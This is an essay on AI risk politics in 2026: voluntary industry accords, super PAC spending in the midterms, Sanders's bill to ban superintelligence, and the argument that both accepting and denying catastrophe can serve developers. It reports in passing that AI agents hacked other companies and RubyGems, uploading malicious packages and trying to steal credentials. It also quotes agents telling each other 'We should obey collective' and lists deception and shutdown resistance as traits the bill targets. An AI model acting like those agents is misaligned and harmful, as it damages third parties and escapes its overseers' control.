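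Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. "They're going to be policing each other", he told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories promised independent audits, which California's legislators had removed from SB 53 a year earlier, but no court can enforce that promise. OpenAI had called voluntary self-policing insufficient five weeks before its president signed the accord.

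This is what Gebru means by self-regulation, and September's warnings very likely hastened it. It is less clear that the warnings saved the companies from stricter rules. Trump had been trying to remove AI laws since taking office, so without the warnings he might well have asked for nothing. The accord would be a victory for developers if it reduced support for a law that Congress was otherwise going to pass. Its signatories did acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. They also included Zuckerberg and Huang, who have mostly played down the danger and got the same lenient terms as Amodei.

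### Telling capture from sincere support

A rule that suits a company doesn't show that the company has captured the regulator. A restaurant owner with a clean kitchen has little to fear from health inspectors, and she gains when they close the dirty restaurant next door. She may support inspections for that reason, or because she doesn't want people to get sick, or both. Her customers are better off either way. We can tell what motivates a company only from cases where safety and profit conflict.

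Support for regulation is better evidence of a company's sincerity when the regulation could hurt the company. A sincere company and a cynical one would both have endorsed the final SB 53, which mostly required Anthropic to keep doing what it was already doing, so the endorsement is very little evidence of which kind Anthropic is. Its opposition to the ban on state laws is somewhat better evidence, because the ban would have spared Anthropic from future laws it might not like. Its June statement is stronger evidence still, because Anthropic made it while the government was blocking its best models. The statement repeated Anthropic's view that the government should have the power to "block unsafe deployments", provided that a statute laid down a fair and open process.

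A company's requests for amendments are also revealing, because few people read them. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes that weakened SB 1047. In 2025, having endorsed SB 53, it argued that developers should disclose more about their tests and that regulators should be able to update the rules. Legislators had just removed the attorney general's power to make some of those updates, so Anthropic was asking for more than its opponents had allowed. But it asked after the bargaining was over, when the request was unlikely to hurt it.

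A company that wanted regulation to shield it from competitors would try to bring small firms under the rules, and would prefer requirements that only a large legal department could meet. But Anthropic praised SB 53 for exempting startups. Anthropic's proposal for a shared jailbreak standard deserves more suspicion, and outsiders could check whether small developers and independent researchers get a say in how the scores work.

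Gebru's concern suggests that the hardest test is whether a company accepts punishment by people it does not control. It is easier for a company to support publishing a plan than paying damages to anyone its model injures, or submitting to auditors who report to the state instead of to the company's own board. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which members of Congress have introduced, may soon provide that test. Gebru will have been right about OpenAI and Anthropic if they ask for mandatory rules in public while their lobbyists get the penalties removed, as the trade groups did in California.

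## Whether denying the danger also serves developers

The trade groups that weakened California's bills mostly didn't talk about catastrophe, and some of the richest people in the industry deny that there is any such danger. If a belief is suspect because it helps developers, then denying the danger is suspect too, even when a critic of AI hype does it. This argument uses the same reasoning as the claim that conceding the danger means siding with developers.

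1. Some developers and investors say that AI could not be catastrophic.
2. Whoever denies the catastrophic premise repeats what they say.
3. The denial benefits developers, because it removes a reason to restrain them.
4. So whoever denies the premise sides with developers, whatever they intend.

The third step is at least as plausible as its counterpart in the claim that conceding the danger means siding with developers. A senator who thinks AI might kill everyone has a reason to vote for audits, shutdown powers or a ban that a senator who thinks it is elaborate autocomplete lacks.

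But if both arguments are sound, nearly everyone with an opinion about the danger is on the developers' side, and the accusation doesn't help identify the industry's allies. A critic could answer this objection by showing that one of the two beliefs helps developers much more than the other. That requires evidence about the beliefs' effects, and an executive having said the same thing doesn't provide it.

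David Futrelle's essay *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* borrows the word "denier" from arguments about climate change. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, writes that he first used "AI risk denier" in a 2015 paper. Futrelle compares the summer's reports of misbehaving AI to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one can assume there are more. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed one such case. OpenAI acknowledged a hack of a German wiki after Reuters reported it. On 11 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also hit RubyGems, a code repository that programmers across the industry rely on. OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign", but the researchers who discovered them said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials.

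That same weekend, Sam Altman publicly supported a slower pace of development. So his company was warning about its future models while playing down what its current ones had already done, and it may have benefited from both.

### The people who play it down

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people expect intelligent machines to want power because humans do, but that humans evolved this drive as social animals whose ancestors did better by dominating others. Machines have no such ancestry, so on this view they will not want to dominate anyone unless somebody builds them that way. Safety researchers reply that a machine without this drive would still have reason to seek power if power helped it reach some other goal.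 Which side is right does not depend on LeCun's having worked for Meta.

LeCun has also come very close to claiming that people who warn of catastrophe are siding with developers. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He told Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. Meta was giving its models away at the time and stood to lose from such a ban. If repeating an executive's claim means taking the executive's side, then a hype critic who tells a safety researcher that the researcher is helping the industry is siding with Meta. Nobody should accept that conclusion, which is a good reason to drop the rule.

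In the essay where he divided people worried about AI into Baptists and bootleggers, Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is not alive and so doesn't want anything. Richard Seymour, a socialist who presumably shares almost none of Andreessen's aims, made a similar objection in Jacobin, that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. Andreessen concludes that governments should leave AI companies alone. In a manifesto that October, he wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

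Jensen Huang has a plainer interest, since Nvidia sells the chips. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he has called the risks overblown. It also reports that stocks slipped on the morning of 14 September because a slower buildout could reduce demand for chips and construction materials. This was only one morning, but the fall would worry Huang, and stocks should have risen if the sales argument were right.

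### Trump and the "hoax"

President Trump denied the danger most loudly. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reports that on 13 September he warned against slowing AI down but did not oppose some guardrails. *'I am the hoax buster'* (RTL Today, 2026) reports that the next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, called himself "the Hoax Buster", and compared the fear to warnings about climate change. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That afternoon he phoned Huang, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

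Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, thinks Trump was adding his own grievances to a story his Silicon Valley allies were already telling. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering a year earlier, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that September's alarm was a coordinated "psyop", tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI.

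Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant it as a criticism of their business sense. Hype critics reject the same warnings because they think the warnings make the companies rich, so Trump and these critics can't both be right about the financial effect. In the same series of posts, Trump took credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the danger is a hoax, unless he meant only misuse.

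Denial may serve a government as well as a company. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 reports in *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI* (2026) that Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market, thinks Trump opposes a slowdown because AI construction is holding up the economy. Burry is a prominent skeptic of the AI boom and has his own reasons for calling the economy fragile, but Trump could have this motive whatever he believes about robots.

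Trump softened his position within weeks, signing the voluntary accord with the AI companies fifteen days after the "hoax" posts. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that in November he told *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails" and said he was open to working with Democrats on them, provided the guardrails didn't leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

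Reporters disagree about what he said next. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" in its headline. The wording matters because a president who opposes only globalist regulation could still sign a strict American law, which one who opposes robust regulation presumably wouldn't do. Either way, he still opposed slowing down in November, though his description of the danger had changed a good deal since September.

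### What the election money bought

Votes and donations are harder to dismiss than speeches. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), and by the following April it said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios, 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*). Its largest donors include Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

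We can infer from the donations what these people want from Congress, but not what they believe about extinction. Brockman's chief executive has been warning about superhuman AI since 2015. Still, someone certain that AI could never be catastrophic would want much the same laws as Leading the Future does.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of Anthropic's money went to elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a group whose other costs are covered can ask its other donors for election money.

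The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Outside spending totaled more than $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the election. Bores lost narrowly to another supporter of AI regulation, Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supports a moratorium on building data centers, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favors regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous.

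This is better evidence for the mirror-image argument than anything LeCun or Andreessen said. Bores had helped pass a law based on the premise that AI could be catastrophic. If talk of catastrophe were reliably good for developers, the president of OpenAI and two of the industry's leading investors would have had no reason to pay for a campaign against him. But the industry was divided, since some of the money on the other side also came from a developer. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, groups favoring lighter rules had spent $22 million across the country and groups favoring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million.

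After the primary the money mostly went into hiding. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. These were some of the larger sums in races that went to a vote on 3 November, including money the groups had spent in the primaries:

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
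| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, with an allied group | – | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | – | Flint conceded |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama, 2nd District | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
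| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Neither record is impressive. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by technology money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But the $250 million combines two industries. About $170 million came from cryptocurrency, including $64 million spent in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. AI groups spent $79 million in 68 House and Senate races. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank, and Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

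Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had records it rated favorable to AI. That figure means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar ratings. Opposition to data centers themselves is much clearer. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, and Graham lost to an opponent who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

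### Tobacco, oil and AI

Both sides compare AI companies to cigarette makers but draw nearly opposite lessons. In December 1953 the heads of several American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss research linking smoking to disease. They decided to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly, and they kept saying "more research is needed" for decades. Oil companies did something similar. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023 that Exxon's own scientists had predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s onward, while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty of climate science.

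Yampolskiy uses these cases to explain why people in the AI industry deny the danger. He cites Upton Sinclair's remark that a man has trouble understanding something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. He expected people in the industry to resist regulation, because any concession could lead to extra costs, a moratorium or a ban. This explanation fits Leading the Future's donors fairly well, but not Evan Hubinger, who says the company that pays him might help kill everyone.

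In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch (2026) argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's strategy of asking for more evidence of present harm. He says they fill the debate with talk of possible future harm, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look small and lets the companies claim that only they can control what they are building. He adds that even the nuclear industry, which had real catastrophes to discuss, always played them down.

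He is right that this is new, since tobacco executives never said that cigarettes might end civilization. His best evidence is a speech from September 2023 in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. He also points out that official documents on AI from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks.

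His account of what the strategy achieved is less convincing. He suggests that executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 to distract politicians from the AI Act, which the European Union was then negotiating. Musk signed that letter and went on to build AI anyway, which does look bad, but Altman and Amodei didn't sign it. OpenAI itself lobbied to soften the act, much as tobacco companies have lobbied to weaken regulation. Worry about large-scale danger also led to extra duties in the act for the most powerful general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for such models with codes of conduct. Mistral, which has never emphasized the risk of extinction, had been lobbying against the rules.

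The older pattern fits AI companies best when they discuss harm that has already happened. Kayser-Bril himself notes that in a March 2026 trial over addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products. OpenAI's use of "benign" also fits, as do the agreements it once used to keep departing employees quiet. Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private would also fit, if true, because the tobacco and oil companies did their worst damage by saying one thing in private and another in public.

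Spending against regulation also has a precedent, though a more recent one. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry raised an enormous fund to punish its opponents, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) describes Leading the Future as an attempt to repeat that success. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hate data centers and AI systems that might take their jobs "and maybe kill us all". If he is right about the last part, apocalyptic talk helped make the industry's money so unwelcome.

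The tobacco comparison doesn't hold for superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet and so has no victims to count. By the 1950s researchers could count dead smokers, so calls for more research were mostly a way to avoid an answer. Yampolskiy, who is not neutral, accepts this difference. He calls dismissing the risks of existing systems denial, but doubting the risks of future ones only skepticism, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test them. By that standard, someone who dismisses the RubyGems attack is more like a tobacco executive than LeCun is when he argues about where the desire for power comes from.

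### The hype critics' answer

Gebru, Bender and Hanna can reply that their denial doesn't excuse developers. They don't believe in superintelligence, but they think developers are doing serious harm and should answer for it. Gebru wants the companies held liable under existing law, and other hype critics want protection for workers or limits on data centers. Andreessen argues that AI won't kill us and that the companies should therefore be left alone. Hype critics accept something like his premise but reject his conclusion.

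Suppose a woman who lives downstream from a chemical plant is suing its owners for poisoning the river. She also thinks that the plant could never explode, and that her neighbors who worry about explosions got the idea from films. The owners would gladly quote her on explosions, but they would not think of her as a friend.

November's votes give the answer some practical support. Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their own community, according to a Gallup survey that Newsweek cites, and people can vote against one without having an opinion about superintelligence. Losing a data center site probably hurts a developer more than the $1 million fine in SB 53. In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future bought an advertisement that promoted AI and warned voters that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit", White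 reports. The group apparently saw no difference worth mentioning between the two, although the writer in The Nation who praised Ocasio-Cortez at Sanders's expense in July thought they differed a good deal on AI.

But the answer relies on the general rule that a belief about AI helps or hurts developers depending on what a person goes on to demand. Safety researchers can appeal to the same rule, and hype critics who use it have to apply it to them too. Nate Soares accepts that advanced AI could be catastrophic and concludes that nobody should build superintelligence, so his acceptance excuses developers no more than Gebru's denial does.

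She might object that the cases differ, because an investor who hears Soares will remember only that the product is powerful and ignore his call to ban it. That could happen, but a senator who wants an excuse to do nothing could also hear Bender call talk of extinction a scam and ignore her call to hold companies accountable. Nobody has measured either effect, so the objection can't show that only one group helps developers.

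Hype critics can be wrong about the danger even if they aren't helping developers. Some of their remedies would reduce it anyway. If OpenAI had to pay for every system its agents broke into, it would probably guard its tests more carefully, and fewer data centers would mean less computing power for training. But if Hubinger's 10 percent is anywhere near right, laws on liability, labor and data centers would leave much of the danger in place, because a company could obey all of them while training a model it did not know how to control.

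## Accepting the danger while opposing the developers

People can accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic and still oppose its developers. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar accept the danger, and on 23 September 2026 they unveiled a bill under which people who train a model nobody knows how to control could go to prison for up to 20 years.

### The bill

Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, the same day OpenAI released its Astra model. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

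The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, count a system as superintelligent if it passes either of these tests:

- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to do so.
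- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The first test is much broader than the usual meaning of "superintelligence", which is an AI that outperforms humans at virtually everything. A system that equalled people at a lot of things would count, and a judge could reasonably decide that some models already on sale do. Casar also drew attention to a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include a system's ability to deceive humans, which plenty of chatbots already have, and its ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or to modify its own functions.

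Companies would have to send the department their plans before developing an advanced model and get its approval before releasing one. The department would monitor models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting a shutdown command. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the law, which could be difficult. A company that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company. The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The United States would also use international agreements and export controls to try to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

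Sanders repeats what developers say, but he uses their words against them. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted what the companies had promised to do if their technology outgrew their ability to handle it safely. Meta had said it would "stop development", OpenAI that it would "halt further development", and Anthropic that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The senator's office complained that none of them had done much to keep these promises, and presented the bill as a way to make them do so.

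Some of the bill's public supporters work for AI developers, even though it could shut down much of their employers' work. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out wonderfully or terribly and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Another supporter, Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking only for himself, thinks the present path will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

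Some people who worry about superintelligence did not support the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, did not endorse the bill. He told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking the subject seriously, but he favored "a more measured approach."

The bill didn't yet have a number on the day its sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, had said that companies should police safety themselves and that a moratorium would let China catch up.

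Sanders's objections to the industry also go well beyond superintelligence. In June he introduced a bill for a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a public wealth fund. In March he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on data centers. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, described it as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". Their joint proposal makes it harder to argue, as a writer in The Nation did in July, that Ocasio-Cortez ignores the industry's story while Sanders falls for it.

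### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September, eight days before he unveiled the bill, Sanders appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event in Washington organized by the Future of Life Institute. Steve Bannon, the right-wing strategist who worked in Trump's first White House, also appeared. The day before, Curi (2026) had reported in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* that Jacob Coxon would join them. Several hundred people attended, according to Stan (2026) in *Hit the brakes*.

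The speakers also addressed issues other than extinction. Sanders warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and challenged AI executives to stop funding super PACs that attack candidates who want serious guardrails. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) lists religious leaders and child safety advocates among the participants, including parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. On that day, at least, talk of catastrophe brought these parents a larger audience, which counts somewhat against the argument that such talk distracts people from present harms.

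Sanders and Bannon agreed about the industry's power but disagreed about nearly everything they would do next. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party and deny China American chips (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). He also thought Congress was too slow and that Trump should act by executive order. The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI.

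The event grew out of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles published in March. Its signatories want humans to stay in charge of AI and companies to answer for the harm they do. More than 900 people have signed, including Bannon; Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser; and Mustafa Suleyman, an AI executive at Microsoft. Suleyman's signature is a reason for some suspicion. If an executive at one of the world's largest AI companies is happy to sign the declaration, it probably doesn't threaten his company very much, whereas Sanders's bill does.

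### The 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute had already brought many of these people together on 22 October 2025, around a demand that was more specific. The signatories of Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in place until both of these conditions hold:

1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
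2. "strong public buy-in".

Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists some of the first people to sign, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the pope on AI, Prince Harry, Rice and Bannon. More than 50,000 people had signed soon after the launch, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the count later passed 71,000. The signatories have little in common, and it's hard to think of a commercial interest that would explain why they all signed.

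Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" because it would only require adequate safety measures. That description fits the first condition. Governments already don't let companies sell a drug until the evidence shows it is safe, and nobody calls this a ban on drugs. The second condition goes further, since it would let the public reject a superintelligence even if every scientist considered it safe. Someone who signed the proposal can't consistently believe that superintelligence is coming whatever people want.

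The statement doesn't specify who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus. Hinton and Yann LeCun have disagreed about the danger for years, so the first condition might never be met, and the prohibition would then last as long as the permanent one in Sanders's bill. Still, the two proposals differ in principle, because someone who signs the statement can hope to have superintelligence one day. That gives some support to Bender and Hanna's view that people who warn about AI and people who promote it ultimately want the same thing.

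A poll the institute published with the statement found that 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This doesn't follow, because someone can want more regulation and also want the United States to develop it first.

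### Phillips and Lovely

Leigh Phillips, a socialist, answers other socialists in an essay in Jacobin. Richard Seymour had called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" on X, and Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing magazine, had asked how AI would actually kill everyone. Phillips concedes that Silicon Valley has hyped cryptocurrency and the metaverse at great expense and to little effect, and that humanity has survived earlier predictions of doom from overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug, self-copying nanomachines and the Large Hadron Collider.

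But Phillips points out that the moral of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" isn't that there are no wolves. False alarms are harmful because they leave people unprepared for a true one, so each alarm has to be judged on its own evidence. Phillips also names people who have warned about AI but have none to sell, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who is worried about what AI could do to the banking system.

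This doesn't answer Robinson's question, but Phillips doesn't entirely need to answer it. He argues that readers can find extinction implausible and still conclude that advanced AI is far more dangerous than hype critics admit. That claim is weaker than Coxon's or Soares's. Bailey's view supports it well but gives little support to the claim about extinction, since a banking collapse would be a disaster that most people survived.

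Phillips wants workers and the state to confront the companies together. The caption above his essay in Jacobin calls this a "pincer movement" of labor power and state regulation, and criticizes people who demonize whistleblowers as "tech bros" or manual workers as "class traitors". The manual workers are presumably those who build data centers and would lose jobs if campaigners stopped the construction. Labor has so far had less success than regulation, at least at Google, which signed its Pentagon contract despite years of employee protests.

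Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete* suggests why labor's leverage over AI companies may weaken. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". Lovely takes the company at its word and, according to the review in Jacobin, asks readers to think of AGI as a machine that produces labor itself, which would free the owners of capital from their dependence on workers. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If Lovely is right, unions have to use their power over AI companies before those companies build AGI, because they may have little left afterward.

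Lovely sorts people into worriers, critics and accelerationists, and notes that each pair agrees about something. Worriers and critics both want to restrain the industry, while critics and accelerationists both think hypothetical threats shouldn't determine policy. He calls himself a "reformer". In his view, a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide and an AGI that threatens national security both result from "competitive pressure, concentrated power, and a staggering lack of accountability".

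If he is right, campaigners don't have to choose between present harms and future catastrophe, because the same reforms would reduce both. That is probably true of accountability, but it is less clear for the other two, which can conflict. Breaking OpenAI into three companies, for example, would make power less concentrated but add two competitors to the race.

Lovely's argument also depends on taking the companies' ambitions seriously, which hype critics would call a mistake. But workers have reason to organize against an employer that is spending hundreds of billions of dollars trying to replace them, whether or not it is likely to succeed.

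### Torres against both

Émile Torres rejects both the developers and much of the movement that warns about them. Torres opposes building superintelligence, but mostly for a different reason from Soares's. Torres thinks even an "aligned" superintelligence would be a disaster for humans, because the utopia it was built to deliver would be populated by digital posthumans instead.

Torres calls a ban on such technologies "the most obvious option". Torres's argument for a ban holds whether the chance of losing control of a superintelligence is 1 percent or 90 percent, so Torres doesn't have to accept Hubinger's estimate or anyone else's. Torres also scorns the idea that a superintelligence would "magically create a cosmic utopia", but that is a doubt about its benefits, not about whether it could do harm.

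Torres's idea of alignment is too narrow for much of what alignment researchers now do. Alex Turner, for example, explained why he wanted to keep Google DeepMind's models out of autonomous weapons without invoking planet-sized computers. And people Torres distrusts now share Torres's central complaint. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* condemns "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. An institute that has campaigned about existential risk for more than a decade organized its assembly around that document.

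### What Sanders's critics say

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna have criticized Sanders since well before September. In May, they and their guest, the technology policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, devoted a podcast episode to a panel he had hosted on "The Existential Threat of AI", which featured Tegmark. Bender and Hanna billed the panel as the latest stop on "Bernie's descent into doomerism". In their September reading list, Bender and colleagues wrote of "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions" and of policymakers "who should know better" adopting Big Tech's narrative along with "its most inhumane inclinations".

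Hype critics have evidence that Sanders got part of his case from the industry. His office published the text of a March 2026 bill that quotes warnings from Musk, Demis Hassabis, Amodei and Altman. In one, Musk calls AI "far more dangerous than nukes". They would find it strange to distrust these men about wages, privacy and electricity bills but believe them about the power of their own products.

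The objection extends even to bills that would ban the technology. Congress doesn't ban perpetual motion machines, because nobody thinks anyone can build one. A senator who proposes 20 years in prison for building a superintelligence uses the authority of his office to tell the public that somebody might build one soon. On this view, a harsher bill advertises the technology more effectively.

This is clever, but it would count against banning anything that doesn't exist yet. Many countries have outlawed human cloning, although nobody is known to have cloned a person, and these laws don't seem to have helped the cloning business. Besides the executives' warnings, Sanders's office quotes messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another during the summer's break-in, such as "We should obey collective". He also uses the executives' warnings as admissions. He told reporters that if the companies'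 leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them continue. A critic who thinks the executives are exaggerating can still say that they should accept the consequences of their claims.

The alliance with Bannon is a stronger objection. Sharing a stage with Sanders makes Bannon more respectable to people on the left, and some of them will think no AI law is worth that. There is also a practical problem, because allies who disagree about most things tend to win whatever their most powerful member and their opponents can both accept. Bannon and Amodei both want to cut China off from American chips, and Amodei has argued for years that chip controls keep democracies ahead. Sanders's own bill mentions export controls as a way to prevent superintelligence abroad. The coalition could easily end up with tighter controls on China and no pause at home, which would suit Anthropic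 but not Nvidia.

Bannon's preference for executive action carries a similar risk. Trump's officials had already used executive power to control the release of AI models in June, under rules that the public still couldn't read months later.

Sanders may still be right to share a stage with Bannon. Laws in a divided Congress usually need votes from people who dislike each other, and opponents of data centers also have unlikely allies. But the alliance has drawbacks even if the danger is real, and Sanders's supporters should want to know what compromise Bannon would accept.

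### Four combinations

The rows of the table below show whether people accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The columns show whether they want developers to keep building more powerful models, or want governments to stop the developers or hold them accountable for the harm they do.

| | Supports the developers | Opposes the developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the danger** | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar, Nate Soares, Leigh Phillips, Garrison Lovely |
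| **Denies the danger or plays it down** | Marc Andreessen, Jensen Huang | Emily Bender, Alex Hanna, Timnit Gebru, Richard Seymour |

Some people don't fit neatly into the table. Amodei wants a slower pace but also wants Anthropic to keep building. Hubinger thinks AI may well kill everyone but works at Anthropic. Cerón Uribe and Scholz work for developers but want Congress to ban what those developers are trying to make, so they fit the left column by employment but the right by their views. Torres clearly belongs in the right column but could go in either row.

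Even so, there are people in all four cells. Accepting the danger doesn't commit a person to supporting the developers, since the top right cell, for people who accept the danger and oppose the developers, includes a senator who has sponsored a bill. Denying the danger doesn't commit anyone to supporting them either, since Gebru and Andreessen both deny it but only Andreessen supports the developers.

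The table doesn't show how many people belong in each cell. Perhaps most of those who accept the danger end up trusting a careful-sounding company to deal with it, and Sanders is an exception. Researchers could find out with a representative survey that included both questions, but not from a list of well-known people.

It also doesn't address a large part of the siding claim. The columns record what people want, but the claim is about what happens "whatever they intend". Sanders could want to dissolve OpenAI and still increase the public's awe of it. To address this, the columns would have to show whether each person helps or harms developers on balance, and nobody has the evidence to fill them in.

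### Helping developers by accident

An opponent may even advertise AI more effectively than a supporter. People expect Altman to call his product powerful, so they learn little when he does. When Sanders, a socialist who wants to tax and break the industry, says that its machines could overthrow a government, they may take it as a concession from the other side. Sanders also reaches people who would never listen to Altman.

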